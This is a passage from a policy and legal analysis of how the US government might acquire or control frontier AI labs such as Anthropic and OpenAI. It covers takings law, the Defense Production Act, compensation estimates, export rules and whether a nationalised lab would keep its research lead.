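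One reader, who had turned down a chance to invest in Anthropic when it was worth $1 billion, objected that the model would reward founders and early investors for making the world more dangerous. Someone replied that these people had invested under the existing rules, and that governments could tax enormous gains more heavily without confiscating the companies.

### The reply from supporters of public ownership

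People who favour public ownership can accept most of this account of 2026 and still object to how the government used its power. No statute set out when officials could hold back a model, and the public had little way to judge their reasons. When the Pentagon reaffirmed its designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk in June, the company complained that nobody had told it promptly (Miller 2026, *US DoD reaffirmed Anthropic's supply chain risk designation, appeals court told*). The commission in the Sanders bill would at least have to publish its votes.

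Improvised controls also depend on who is president. Trump revoked Biden's 2023 order on sharing safety-test results on his first day back in office in January 2025, and the next president could drop Trump's June 2026 order just as easily. Selling a public stake worth trillions of dollars would take much longer and would presumably need Congress's approval.

But repealing a licensing law would also require an act of Congress, so this argument supports legislation at least as much as ownership. Ownership would add the power to direct a lab's research and a claim on its profits, neither of which a government needs if it only wants to stop dangerous releases.

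## Legal routes for transferring model intellectual property, and what they would cost

Congress could regulate frontier models without acquiring them, but acquiring them raises two further legal problems. A president generally needs authority from Congress to seize private property, and the Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay "just compensation" for such an acquisition, which lawyers call a taking. The main limits come from two Supreme Court cases, one about steel mills and the other about pesticides.

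### Steel mills and pesticide data

In April 1952, during the Korean War, American steelworkers were about to strike. President Truman thought a stoppage would endanger the troops, so he ordered his commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, to take over most of the country's steel mills. The companies' presidents stayed on as managers for the government, but the companies sued. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, the Supreme Court ruled against Truman six to three.

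Justice Hugo Black wrote that a president's power has to come from an act of Congress or from the Constitution, and that Truman had neither. Two statutes let the president take property, but the government admitted it hadn't met their conditions. In 1947 Congress had considered letting presidents seize plants during labour disputes and decided against it. Justice Robert Jackson added a test that courts still use: a president's power is strongest when Congress approves, uncertain when Congress has been silent, and weakest when the president acts against its wishes.

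Congress could therefore authorise the seizure of a lab. A president acting alone would probably be in the weakest position, because Congress has since let its main requisition law lapse. The government's lawyers would reply that a steel strike is a poor comparison for a model that could disable the electricity grid. Three justices accepted an emergency argument in 1952, so this one has some chance of succeeding.

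*Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto Co.* (1984) is a closer parallel to AI, because it concerned property that a government can copy. To sell a pesticide, Monsanto had to give the Environmental Protection Agency its test data, which had cost more than $23.6 million to produce. In 1978 Congress let the agency use one company's data to assess a rival's product, and publish some of the data. Monsanto argued that this took its trade secrets.

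The Court agreed that a trade secret is property. Its value comes from preventing others from using it, so a company can lose the secret even if it keeps every document. But Monsanto's right to compensation depended on when it had submitted the data.

| Date of submission | What the company could expect | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Before October 1972 | No promise of secrecy | No taking |
| October 1972 to September 1978 | A legal promise of confidentiality | A taking, if the agency broke the promise |
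| After September 1978 | Known rules allowing use and disclosure | No taking |

The Court also refused to stop the agency from using the data, because Monsanto could sue for payment afterwards. Ackerman's plan would give the owners nothing, but a court might well let an authorised seizure go ahead and then order the government to pay.

By the same reasoning, a government that copied a lab's weights and used them would owe the lab money, even though the lab still had the originals. Congress might avoid some of this liability by announcing in advance that labs must deposit every future model as a condition of releasing it, because a lab that then applied for permission to release a model would be in a similar position to Monsanto after 1978.

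*Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015) limits that approach. Raisin growers had to hand over part of their crop to the government, 47% of it in one year, and the Court held that this was a taking. It refused to treat selling raisins as a special privilege that the government could grant in exchange for part of the crop. It distinguished *Monsanto* as a case about disclosing the hazards of dangerous products. A compulsory deposit for safety testing would therefore be fairly easy to defend, but a deposit that let the government run the model for its own purposes would be more like the taking in *Horne*.

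### The American routes

| Route | What it reaches | Who must approve | What it leaves behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negotiated purchase | Anything from one copy to the whole company | The seller; Congress for the money | Staff who choose to leave |
| Statute taking the company | Shares or assets | Congress and the president | Staff; some property abroad |
| Statute taking only the models | Weights, code, data and written methods | Congress and the president | The company, its computers and tacit knowledge |
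| Use under 28 U.S.C. 1498 | Patented inventions and copyrighted works | The agency using them | Trade secrets |
| Defense Production Act orders | Priority supply, information and scarce capacity | The president or an agency with delegated powers | Ownership of the models |
| Secrecy order | Inventions in patent applications | The patent office, on a defence agency's advice | Unpatented methods; possession of the models |
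| Purchase from an insolvent firm | Assets offered for sale | A bankruptcy judge; Congress for the money | Staff; contracts that can't be transferred |

#### Buying or taking the company

If the owner sells willingly, the takings problem does not arise, but an agency still needs money from Congress. Under the Government Corporation Control Act, it also needs specific legal authority to acquire a corporation that will act as a government agency. Huddleston and DeHaven point out that the Trump administration has bought minority stakes in more than 20 companies without clear government-wide authority. They also doubt that such deals are ordinary sales, because the government controls the seller's contracts and permits.

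These stakes have been small compared with the value of a frontier lab. In May 2026 the government said it would put $2 billion into nine quantum-computing companies (discussed in Avi-Yonah, 2026, *Should the Government Control the Major AI Firms?*). That is about a thousandth of Anthropic's value. Anthropic's founders could probably also block a sale with their special voting share.

Buying a copy of a model would be simpler than seizing it, and the contract could include updates and help from the lab's engineers, which a seizure would not guarantee. Under US defence procurement rules, the government usually gets unlimited rights in software whose development it has fully funded. For commercial software that a company developed with its own money, it normally gets the same licence as other customers. The government would therefore get more control over a new model by funding its development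 than it would by licensing an existing one.

If the labs refused to sell, Congress could take their shares, their assets or only their models. The Constitution allows the government to take private property only for "public use", but courts interpret this broadly, and national security would easily qualify. The law could name a particular owner. In 1974 Congress took custody of Richard Nixon's presidential papers and tapes, after he had made an agreement that would have allowed the tapes to be destroyed eventually. The Supreme Court upheld the law in 1977. An appeals court decided in 1992 that Nixon was entitled to compensation, and in 2000 the government agreed to pay his estate $18 million.

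This may be the nearest American precedent for taking files into public custody. The government took possession long before anyone agreed on a price. But a model would be harder to separate from its owner than a collection of tapes, because the government would also need the software and data that make the model useful.

Reuven Avi-Yonah, a tax scholar, recommends a "golden share", which gives the government decisive rights without a large economic stake. Britain used such shares in privatised utilities, and the US government has one in U.S. Steel. A golden share could let officials veto a model's release, but would not give them the weights. It might also reduce the value of the other shares, so their owners could still demand compensation.

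#### Patents and copyrights, but not trade secrets

Under 28 U.S.C. 1498, the federal government and its authorised contractors can use a patented invention or copyrighted work without the owner's permission. The owner can't get a court order to stop them, but can claim "reasonable and entire compensation" in the Court of Federal Claims. After the anthrax attacks of 2001, the health secretary threatened to buy generic copies of Cipro, Bayer's patented antibiotic. Bayer then cut the government's price from $1.77 to 95 cents a tablet.

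The threat worked because other manufacturers already knew how to make the drug. A patent has to explain the invention publicly, but a trade secret does not. Section 1498 covers patents, copyrights and a few other specified rights, but not trade secrets. If the government used a trade secret without consent, it would face a takings claim under *Monsanto*.

Section 1498 covers the use of something the government already has or can make, but it gives the government no power to enter a data centre or order a lab to deliver a file. Copyright usually protects training code, but it is uncertain whether it protects model weights, because American copyright requires a human author and a computer calculates the weights. To make the section useful for frontier models, Congress would have to extend it to trade secrets and add a duty to deliver them.

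A public body that lawfully obtained a company's trade secrets still couldn't share them freely, because federal employees commit a crime if they disclose such secrets without legal authority. A custody law would need to specify which allies, contractors and rival labs could see them.

#### The Defense Production Act

Under the Defense Production Act, the president can make a company accept a defence order and fill it before its other work. The president can also allocate scarce materials, services and facilities, and officials can demand information. The Cairo Review notes that President Biden's 2023 reporting rules relied on the Act. Most of the Act expires unless Congress keeps renewing it.

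The original Act included a power to requisition equipment, materials and facilities, but Congress let it lapse in 1953. The present Act therefore doesn't support the confiscation Ackerman wants. It could still be used to give a government project priority for computing time at the large cloud companies, which would reduce the labs' capacity without taking their intellectual property.

The Pentagon probably could not have used the Act to force Anthropic to supply a less restricted Claude, as it threatened to do. The Commerce Department's rules let a supplier reject an order for something it doesn't supply, or from a buyer who won't accept its regular terms of sale. Anthropic could have used both exceptions. The Pentagon could have replied that it wanted the same model with two clauses removed from the contract, which is a reasonable argument unless the model itself refuses the work.

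Retraining would be a harder case for the government. jhallard notes that officials' power to order new products was unclear even for ventilators and masks, which are easy to describe. No official can write an exact specification for a model that keeps all its abilities but no longer refuses requests. Some commentators also think forcing a company to change a model's behaviour would raise new constitutional questions. jhallard, who says he isn't offering legal analysis, expects a determined government to change the law if it has to.

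Section 18 of the Selective Service Act of 1948 still lets the president order goods for the armed forces and take possession of a plant whose owner refuses to supply them. It was one of two statutes that Truman's lawyers did not rely on when he seized the steel mills in 1952. Congress wrote it for factories and mines, and courts have not decided whether a trained model counts as an article or material that a plant produces. A president who wanted to seize a lab quickly would probably still try section 18 before claiming an inherent power.

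#### Secrecy orders

The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 allows the patent office to order an inventor to keep an invention secret if a defence agency considers publication dangerous. About 6,000 such orders were in force in the early 2020s. Inventors can claim compensation for harm caused by the order and for any government use of the invention.

An order applies to an invention in a patent application, so it wouldn't cover a training method that a lab had never tried to patent. (Congress went further for atomic weapons in 1946 and barred private patents on them.) Officials also can't classify a private model at will, because President Obama's 2009 order on classification covers only information that belongs to the government, is produced by or for it, or is under its control. A model trained under a classified contract would meet that condition, but one that a lab paid for itself and kept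 to itself generally would not.

#### Buying from an insolvent firm

If a lab went bankrupt, a judge could approve the sale of its weights, code and equipment largely free of its old debts. The government could bid, but so could Microsoft or Google, and the lab's creditors would want the best price. Some data suppliers could refuse to transfer their licences to the buyer, and employees could leave during the process.

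A rescue before bankruptcy would give the government a stronger position. In September 2008 the Federal Reserve agreed to lend the insurer AIG up to $85 billion, and the government got 79.9% of its equity. Starr International, a large shareholder, sued. In 2015 a judge found that the Federal Reserve had no authority to demand the shares but awarded no damages, because the shareholders would probably have lost everything without the loan. An appeals court later ruled that Starr had no right to bring the claim.

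That history supports the plan to wait for a bailout and impose harsh terms. In jhallard's scenario, the government similarly guarantees a lab's payments for computing power in return for board seats. But in 2010 Congress restricted the Federal Reserve's emergency lending to broad programmes, so a rescue of one AI company would probably need another source of money. The plan also requires a company in financial trouble, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic looks close to insolvency at current valuations.

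### The dispute over a tax paid in shares

The Sanders bill would take half of a company's stock without payment, whether or not the company was failing. Ilya Somin, a law professor, argues in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Bernie Sanders' Dangerous and Unconstitutional Plan to Expropriate AI Firms* (2026) that this would be a taking, whatever Congress called it. Otherwise, the government could seize a house and call it a tax payable in land-use rights.

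Somin adds that the government must pay even if it takes only part of a property. He cites *Loretto v. Teleprompter* (1982), in which the Supreme Court found a taking because a New York law made a landlord accept a cable company's equipment on her roof. Landlords usually received one dollar under that law. He gives most weight to control, because an ordinary tax takes money, whereas the senator openly wants votes on how the companies use their property.

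The best reply comes from Bearer-Friend and Polcz, two law professors whose work inspired the bill. Their *What A Tax On AI Can Teach The Left* describes the measure as an excise tax, a tax on an activity, that companies pay in newly issued shares. The bill's wording supports that description, since it applies to companies "engaged in AI trades or businesses", according to Thomson Reuters' *Sanders calls for tax on systemically important AI activity payable in equity*. Courts hardly ever treat a genuine tax as a taking, even a heavy one.

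Payment without cash isn't new either. In *Tax Without Cash*, Bearer-Friend gives the example of a taxpayer who settles a federal income tax bill with a used flatbed truck. He and Polcz rely on a 1929 Supreme Court decision that let Maryland collect a tax in oyster shells. Avi-Yonah mentions a related argument by the economist Dean Baker that the corporate income tax already makes the government something like a 21% partner in every company.

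The oyster case is weaker support than it first appears. In *Horne*, the Court explained that Maryland's oysters belonged to the state before anyone harvested them, whereas the raisins belonged to the growers. Maryland's law also allowed payment in money. Anthropic's shares seem closer to the raisins, but new shares aren't quite like either example because nobody owns them before the company issues them.

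A second constitutional problem would arise if courts ruled that the measure was a "direct" tax. Congress must divide a direct tax among the states by population. Vermont has about 0.2% of the country's people, so it would have to supply roughly $13 billion of a $7 trillion tax, even if it had no large AI company. An excise tax only has to apply the same rules throughout the country.

Glogower (2024) argues that courts should interpret the population rule narrowly, because a broad reading would protect the rich from taxes that Congress has the power to impose. In *Moore v. United States* (2024), the Supreme Court upheld a one-time tax on American shareholders' share of undistributed foreign profits. But the majority left open whether Congress could tax holdings themselves, and four other justices took a narrower view of what counts as taxable income.

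Somin's argument is stronger on control and the tax scholars' is stronger on form, so the result is hard to predict. Allowing payment in cash would make the measure look more like a tax, though Anthropic would struggle to find more than $1 trillion. If Somin's argument prevailed, the government would have to return the shares or pay roughly what they were worth, which would defeat the purpose of the fund.

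### A worked example of compensation

Courts usually set compensation at fair market value, meaning what a willing buyer would pay a willing seller on the date of the taking. Anthropic has had a public share price since 19 November 2026, when its shares closed at $97.17. That price valued the company at about $1.75 trillion, according to ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026).

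By 3 December the share price had reached $121.04, according to 新浪科技's *Anthropic上演大反转* (2026). That values 18 billion shares at about $2.18 trillion, close to the figure in ABC Bourse's *Anthropic s'envole de plus de 9%* (2026). The price had been $73.85 eight days earlier, on 25 November, so a government that took the company then would have owed about $850 billion less.

OpenAI isn't publicly listed, so its value is less certain. The most recent figure, from early November, is a reported $1.25 trillion (Deutscher, 2026). Google DeepMind has no separate market value, so this example leaves it out.

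For comparison, the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* recommends about $1.07 trillion for the year that began in October. This figure is a proposal and excludes military construction and nuclear weapons, but it is a reasonable stand-in for the annual defence budget.

Buying both companies at these values would cost $3.43 trillion, or 3.2 years of defence spending. A negotiated takeover would probably cost more, because buyers of listed companies often pay 20–40% above the market price. A 30% premium would add about $1 trillion. The new owner would also take on the companies' debts and their large commitments for computing power.

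Taking a copy of the weights calls for a different sum. The general rule is to compensate for what the owner loses, whatever the government gains. If V is the company's value and d is the fraction of it that the company loses because of the copy, the compensation is

C = d × V

We assume that taking and using the copy lowers each company's value by 10%. Nobody has measured this loss, so the table also gives a lower and a higher case.

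| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Both | Relative to the defence budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buying the whole company | $2.18 trillion | $1.25 trillion | $3.43 trillion | 320% |
| Copy, 2% loss | $44 billion | $25 billion | $69 billion | 6% |
| Copy, 10% loss | $218 billion | $125 billion | $343 billion | 32% |
| Copy, 30% loss | $654 billion | $375 billion | $1.03 trillion | 96% |

The company's loss would depend mostly on what the government did with the copy. A sealed backup might barely affect sales. If federal agencies used the copy instead of the company's paid service, the company would lose a large customer, and it could lose far more if allied governments offered the copy to their own businesses. Sharing the models with allies, the third step of the full plan, would therefore raise the cost of taking them.

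The US Supreme Court dealt with a smaller version of this problem in *Kimball Laundry Co. v. United States* (1949). The army had taken over a laundry in Omaha for several years, and the company lost the customers it could no longer serve. The Court held that the government had to pay for that lost business as well as for the use of the building and machines.

Copies would also go out of date. Suppose that the government took one copy of each new model, and that every copy removed 10% of the value the companies had left. After n copies it would have paid

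V × (1 − 0.9ⁿ)

Seven copies would cost about 52% of the two companies' original value, or $1.8 trillion, and the government would still not own either company. This assumes that nothing else affects their value. Investors who expected more copying would probably mark the shares down after the first copy, making the early payments larger and the later ones smaller.

The government couldn't reliably lower the price it pays by announcing a takeover and waiting for the shares to fall, because courts generally ignore changes in value caused by the taking itself. Losses from an earlier dispute are harder to separate out. Anthropic would certainly argue that a fair price should be set without counting the damage from its supply chain designation.

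### Across borders

#### A London laboratory with an American owner

Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, but its parent, Alphabet, is American. Congress can't condemn property in London, but it could take Alphabet's shares in its British subsidiaries, or Alphabet itself, and then give instructions as the owner.

A lawsuit over sherry trade marks provides a useful English precedent. Spain nationalised the Rumasa business group in 1983, including the sherry company Williams & Humbert, which then sued in England to recover the Dry Sack trade marks. The group's former owners argued that the English courts would be helping Spain to confiscate property abroad. In 1986 the House of Lords let the case proceed, because Spain had taken the companies within its own territory and the claim belonged to one of them. If the American government owned Alphabet, it could use similar reasoning to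 support a claim to DeepMind's secrets.

Britain could still intervene under the National Security and Investment Act 2021, which lets ministers review and block a change of control over an AI company, or a transfer of assets such as source code, algorithms and trade secrets. Ministers would have less power over copies of the weights already on Google's American servers.

Parliament could also nationalise the laboratory first. The European Convention on Human Rights protects property in Britain, which has no direct equivalent of the Fifth Amendment. In *Lithgow v. United Kingdom* (1986), former owners of British aircraft and shipbuilding companies complained that they had received much less than their companies were worth. The European Court of Human Rights accepted the British compensation formula and gave governments wide discretion over the amount. It also noted that the stricter protections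 of international law apply to foreign owners. DeepMind's owner, Alphabet, is American, so Britain might have to pay more for DeepMind than for a British-owned laboratory.

#### Foreign shareholders

Bostrom is right that foreign shareholders are entitled to compensation too. In *Russian Volunteer Fleet v. United States* (1931), the Supreme Court held that a Russian company could claim full compensation after the government requisitioned its contracts for two ships.

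Some foreign investors could also take expropriation claims to international arbitrators, under agreements the United States has with several dozen countries. Singapore's state investment fund GIC and the Ontario Teachers' Pension Plan both invested in Anthropic in 2025. GIC could bring a claim under the US–Singapore trade agreement, but the Canadian fund could not bring a similar one, because the agreement that replaced NAFTA in 2020 does not give Canadian investors that right. Agreements that allow these claims usually have exceptions for essential security, which the US government would presumably invoke.

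Foreign shareholders without treaty protection would have a much weaker claim if the US government took only Anthropic's models than if it took their shares. In the *Barcelona Traction* case of 1970, the International Court of Justice held that Belgium couldn't bring a claim for Belgian shareholders when Spain had harmed a company incorporated in Canada. Taking the models would likewise injure the company, which is American, whereas foreign governments could bring a claim on behalf of shareholders whose shares were taken.

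#### Permission to pass weights to an ally

A public body that owned a model might still need permission to send it abroad. American export rules require a licence or an exemption to send controlled technology to another country. Showing the technology to a foreign citizen inside the United States can also require one, which would affect allied researchers working at an American site. The Commerce Department decides most licence applications with the State, Defense and Energy departments. A model built specifically for weapons would probably come under the State Department's stricter rules.

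In January 2025 the Biden administration published a rule requiring licences to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The rule would have given companies based in the United States and 18 partner countries an easier route. The Trump administration withdrew it in May 2025, but in June 2026 used export controls to restrict Mythos 5.

An ally that received the weights would normally need American permission to pass them on, because the controls still apply after the first transfer. Washington would therefore have a legal veto over every later transfer, but it could be hard to enforce against a government that already had a working copy.

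A treaty for an allied project could grant standing permission for transfers. AUKUS, the defence partnership that Australia, Britain and the United States announced in September 2021, is a recent example. In December 2023 Congress passed a law to ease defence trade between the three countries. The State Department's exemption from most licences took effect in September 2024, but it excluded a list of especially sensitive technologies. Frontier model weights would be an obvious candidate for such a list unless the members negotiated otherwise.

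## Whether a laboratory would keep its lead after a takeover

An act of Congress could transfer a lab's shares, data centres and weights to the government, but not its staff. Because a frontier model goes out of date within months, the government would mostly be paying for the staff's ability to train the next one. Critics of nationalisation think a takeover would damage that ability so badly that the lab would fall behind.

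### The takeover scenario

The fullest account of how this might happen is *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, in which jhallard extends Anthropic's real dispute with the Pentagon into an imaginary one:

1. The Pentagon uses its priority powers to get an existing Claude model on its own terms. Within three months the model is no longer among the best, and within a year it may be worse than what hobbyists can run at home.
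2. The Pentagon then gets the newest model, without the disputed terms of service, but Claude itself refuses some of the work.
3. After a legal fight, the government compels Anthropic to retrain the model without the refusals.
4. Staff stop working late and start writing memos to protect themselves. The retrained model takes twice as long as usual.
5. Three or four key people leave within a month, probably starting with senior researchers who work on making models safe. The lab has to reorganise several teams, which slows everyone else.
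6. Investors start to worry about political risk. Raising money gets harder, while the lab still owes billions of dollars for computing power.
7. The government guarantees those payments in return for board seats and more classified work. Security clearances divide the staff, the product falls behind, and customers leave, taking with them the usage data that would have helped train the next model.

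The government ends up controlling a company that is no longer at the frontier.

jhallard calls the events invented and the mechanisms real. Some of the mechanisms do come from experience inside a lab. A handful of specialists can make the difference between a leading model and a mediocre one, and a researcher at the 99th percentile may earn 50 times as much as one at the 75th. Many of the most important researchers already have tens of millions of dollars, so a pay rise wouldn't necessarily keep them.

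The number of departures, the length of the delay and the idea that each setback causes the next are guesses. The last matters most, because a lab that lost four people and then recovered would still be a frontier lab.

The evidence so far counts against step 6. After most of a year fighting the Pentagon, Anthropic was worth about $2.18 trillion in early December. But the Pentagon never got the retrained model it wanted, Anthropic's managers stayed in charge, and staff who approved of the company's refusal had a good reason to stay, which a takeover would remove.

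### What happened when researchers moved

OpenAI has lost senior researchers several times, including around the end of 2020, when Dario Amodei and a group of colleagues left and founded Anthropic. OpenAI stayed ahead for at least two years, and released GPT-4 in March 2023 on the same day that Anthropic released its first Claude. The departures hurt OpenAI later, when Anthropic became one of its strongest competitors. A government that judged a takeover by the lab's next model could miss this kind of damage.

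In 2024 OpenAI lost its chief scientist, its chief technology officer and another co-founder, but it still released o1, its first "reasoning" model, that September. This suggests that a laboratory can survive losing prominent staff when most of the team remains and the new method already works.

A laboratory would be more likely to lose its lead if its whole team left. In 2023, OpenAI's board reinstated Sam Altman after more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to follow him to Microsoft, which had offered them jobs.

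Meta's expensive recruits had apparently still not caught up by December 2026. *美国大模型为何再度领先？* (Qi Ruifeng, 2026) reports that models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google held almost all of the top ten places that month in a ranking by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. But Meta was trying to assemble a team, whereas a takeover would begin with one in place. Meta's difficulties are a better argument against letting a lab's staff leave and hiring replacements than against taking over the lab.

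Elon Musk's xAI started in 2023 with researchers from several competitors, built a very large computing cluster, and got close to the frontier in about two years. Two years is quick for a new company, but much longer than the lead a government would be trying to protect.

### Military work and security clearances

The best-known staff revolt over military AI took place at Google in 2018. About 4,000 employees signed a letter against Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage, and about a dozen resigned. Google let the contract lapse, and other companies took over the work.

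Protests have achieved less since then. Google dismissed about 50 employees in 2024 after sit-ins over a contract with the Israeli government, and in 2025 it dropped its promise not to develop AI for weapons. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led OpenAI's robotics work, resigned in March 2026 over the company's agreement with the Pentagon, but the agreement remained in place.

These cases suggest that most staff will tolerate military contracts, but a contract is easier to avoid than a new owner, since a Google engineer who disliked Maven could work on maps. Frontier labs also attract people with strong views about who should control AI. jhallard points out that OpenAI recruited its early staff as a nonprofit, and that Anthropic's founders left OpenAI over safety when leaving looked like a poor financial decision.

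Requiring security clearances could force out staff who wanted to stay. Normally only American citizens can get a full clearance. A foreigner with rare skills can get limited access, but not to top-secret material. jhallard says a "meaningful share" of the labs' staff are on visas or have dual citizenship, but gives no figure.

A rule that only citizens could work on frontier models would probably exclude a large part of the workforce. The think tank MacroPolo studied authors at a leading AI conference in 2022. Among the top fifth of AI researchers working at American institutions, it found that about 38% had taken their first degree in China and 37% in the United States. These figures are only a rough guide, because a Chinese degree doesn't establish someone's present citizenship and the count includes university researchers.

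Clearance delays would be a problem even for citizens. In the mid-2020s a top-secret clearance typically took around eight months, longer than the average American lead over China. Officials could issue temporary clearances, or require full ones only from people who handle the weights or do military work. The Energy Department's national laboratories already take a mixed approach. In fiscal year 2023 they gave about 40,000 foreign citizens access to their sites, information or technology, including more than 8,000 from China and Russia.

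A mixed approach would keep more of the staff but give up some of the security that Aschenbrenner wants from a government project. It would also create the internal barriers in jhallard's scenario, since a researcher without a clearance couldn't always find out why a colleague's training run had failed. jhallard thinks using visas to steer researchers towards favoured labs might do more damage than seizing equipment.

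### How much lead a slowdown would cost

Suppose that a takeover halves a lab's rate of progress for 12 months. The lab makes six months' progress in a year, and so loses six months of its lead over a rival that keeps going at the old speed. In general, the lead afterwards is

G + T(pv − r)

where G is the lead at the start, T is the length of the slowdown in months, v is the lab's normal pace, p is the fraction of that pace it keeps, and r is the rival's pace.

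The research organisation Epoch AI found that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14 months. The slowdown would cut a seven-month lead to one month. Epoch AI also found that the best open-weight models have been an average of four months behind the best closed ones since January 2026. With a four-month lead, the lab would end up two months behind a model that anyone can download. If the government took over only one American lab, the others would probably overtake it almost immediately, because they are usually weeks apart.

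These calculations assume that AI progresses at the pace of 2024 and most of 2025, which may be out of date. METR, an independent evaluator with access to Anthropic's internal data, estimated in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before.

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that a small METR team spent 11 weeks on the study and interviewed about 15 employees. The team tentatively attributed 80% of the current acceleration to AI's help with research. The estimated speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on the benchmark analysis, and is 1.4 times if other labs' models are included.

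Outsiders can't check the estimate properly, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) also points out that the acceleration is much easier to see with Anthropic's unreleased models included. But the faster period covers most of Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, so that amount of government pressure doesn't seem to have slowed the lab much.

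At double the old pace, a lab that slows by half for a year still loses six months, but six months now brings progress that earlier took a year. The table measures everything in months of progress at the old pace and starts with a seven-month lead.

| Lab's normal pace | Lab's pace after the takeover | Rival's pace | Lead after 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 5 behind |
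| 2 | 1 | 1 | 7 |
| 1.4 | 0.7 | 1.4 | 1.4 behind |
| 1.4 | 0.7 | 1 | 3.4 |

The result depends heavily on whether the rival has accelerated too. If it hasn't, a lab that was moving at double speed keeps its whole lead, but the lead would have grown to 19 months without the takeover.

Chinese labs may not be keeping up at the moment. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) puts the possible gap at up to nine months. In Artificial Analysis's ranking, the best American model scores 65, while the leading Chinese model, made by Moonshot, scores 47. Qi notes that part of this difference comes from harder tests introduced in October; the same Moonshot model had ranked fourth in the world on the previous version. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) reports that Moonshot expects the interval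 between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all access to computing power abroad.

A slower American lab would also give Chinese companies fewer new abilities to extract from its models. This would reduce the effect of a takeover on the American lead, at least until the Chinese models caught up.

Would a takeover really halve a lab's progress? Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but didn't take part in its study, uses a simple model in which research labour and computing power for experiments matter about equally. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, applies it to the improvement of training methods. If L is labour and C is computing power, the rate of improvement is proportional to

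√(L × C)

A lab that lost half its research labour would still improve its methods at 71% of the old rate. It would have to lose three-quarters of that labour to slow by half. In theory, the government could make up for the loss of half the labour by doubling the computing power available for experiments.

This model treats researchers as interchangeable, which jhallard denies. If the people who left were the only ones who understood why training runs went wrong, losing 10% of the staff could do more harm than the formula predicts from losing 50%. The few public cases can't settle this, because companies don't publish how much their research slowed after someone resigned.

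### Contractor-run laboratories

People who favour public ownership can reply that thousands of excellent scientists already work in government laboratories. The Energy Department owns 17 national laboratories, and contractors run 16 of them. At Lawrence Livermore in California, the government owns the site and equipment, while a company led by the University of California and Bechtel employs the staff. In 2022 the laboratory's scientists produced the first controlled fusion reaction to release more energy than the lasers delivered to the fuel. It also runs El Capitan, which became the world's fastest supercomputer in 2024.

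A government could take over a frontier lab in the same way, by buying the company and then paying a contractor with the same managers to run it. Researchers would keep their desks and colleagues and wouldn't become civil servants. This would be much less disruptive than Schneier and Nathan Sanders's plan.

Pay would still be difficult. The government normally reimburses contractors for each employee's pay only up to a limit, which was $671,000 in 2025. Agencies can make exceptions for scarce scientists and engineers, but the labs' competitors have offered tens of millions of dollars. Congress would probably have to waive the limit and explain to voters why some people on a public project earned 50 times as much as the president.

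Paying shareholders fairly creates another problem, because many employees hold a lot of stock. The government would be giving its most valuable researchers a large sum in cash just as they were deciding whether to stay. It could offer retention bonuses over several years, at extra cost, but people who are already rich may care more about whether they believe in the project.

The national laboratories also have an advantage in keeping weapons scientists, who can't design nuclear warheads at a start-up. The laboratories wouldn't automatically have that advantage with AI researchers, who could leave and do much the same work elsewhere unless the government had taken over the alternatives too.

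### Taking over every lab at once

jhallard's scenario mostly concerns one company. If Congress took over OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind together, their staff would have fewer places to go. OpenAI's employees could threaten to leave in 2023 because Microsoft had jobs for them, and a sufficiently broad law would prevent a similar offer. Some researchers would still choose a start-up, a foreign lab or early retirement, but many would probably decide that the public project had the best computers and the most interesting work.

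The government could also make it harder to work abroad. Since October 2022, Americans have needed a licence to support advanced chip production in China, and several equipment makers withdrew staff within days of the rule. A similar restriction on AI research might stop people from joining Chinese labs, but it would be awkward to apply it to labs in London or Paris if Britain and France were supposed to be partners in the project.

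Taking over every lab would end domestic competition as well as staff's option of moving to a rival. jhallard expects a state-backed champion to slow down once no rival is close to overtaking it. Merging the labs would also take time. Google merged its two main AI research groups in April 2023, but its models did not regularly top the rankings until about 2025, even though both groups already belonged to the same company. The government could avoid some of this by keeping the labs separate under public ownership and letting them compete, but it would then have to pay for several sets of very expensive training runs.

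### When AI does much of the research

The execution objection weakens if labs depend less on people, as jhallard grants in contrasting a lab that needs 200 irreplaceable researchers with one in which 15 executives supervise largely automated research. The second would be much more like a defence contractor, which the government knows how to manage. The government could replace a chief executive much more easily than it could persuade 200 people to work 80-hour weeks.

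METR's estimate suggests that this change is under way. Cotra argues that if AI has doubled overall progress, it must be speeding up researchers by much more than two times. Some progress comes from using more computing power, so training methods would have to improve two to three times as fast. Because labour is only one of two inputs to those methods, it would have to increase by the square of that, or about four to nine times. New ideas also get harder to find, which raises her rough estimate to ten times. Anthropic's staff informally put their speed-up at about twelve times.

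The government would acquire much of this extra labour along with the weights. But each remaining researcher would direct about ten times as much work as before, so losing a key one could do more harm than it used to. jhallard thinks the last 50 people in a lab might keep enormous influence indefinitely, or might become replaceable sooner than anyone expects.

This gives a government a reason to wait until it can take over a lab without needing most of its staff. jhallard thinks this may be the most likely long-term outcome. For Aschenbrenner, the drawback of waiting is that a few companies would remain in charge during the period when he thinks AI becomes most dangerous. Waiting would also make nationalisation easier by removing the employees who might refuse an unlawful order.

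### The Genesis Mission as a test

The US government already has a large AI programme of its own. In November 2025 the White House announced the Genesis Mission, which aims to use AI to double scientific productivity within a decade (Zhang, 2026, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*). The Department of Energy leads the work and promises "the world's most powerful scientific platform" (*The Genesis Mission*, 2025). More than a dozen federal agencies take part.

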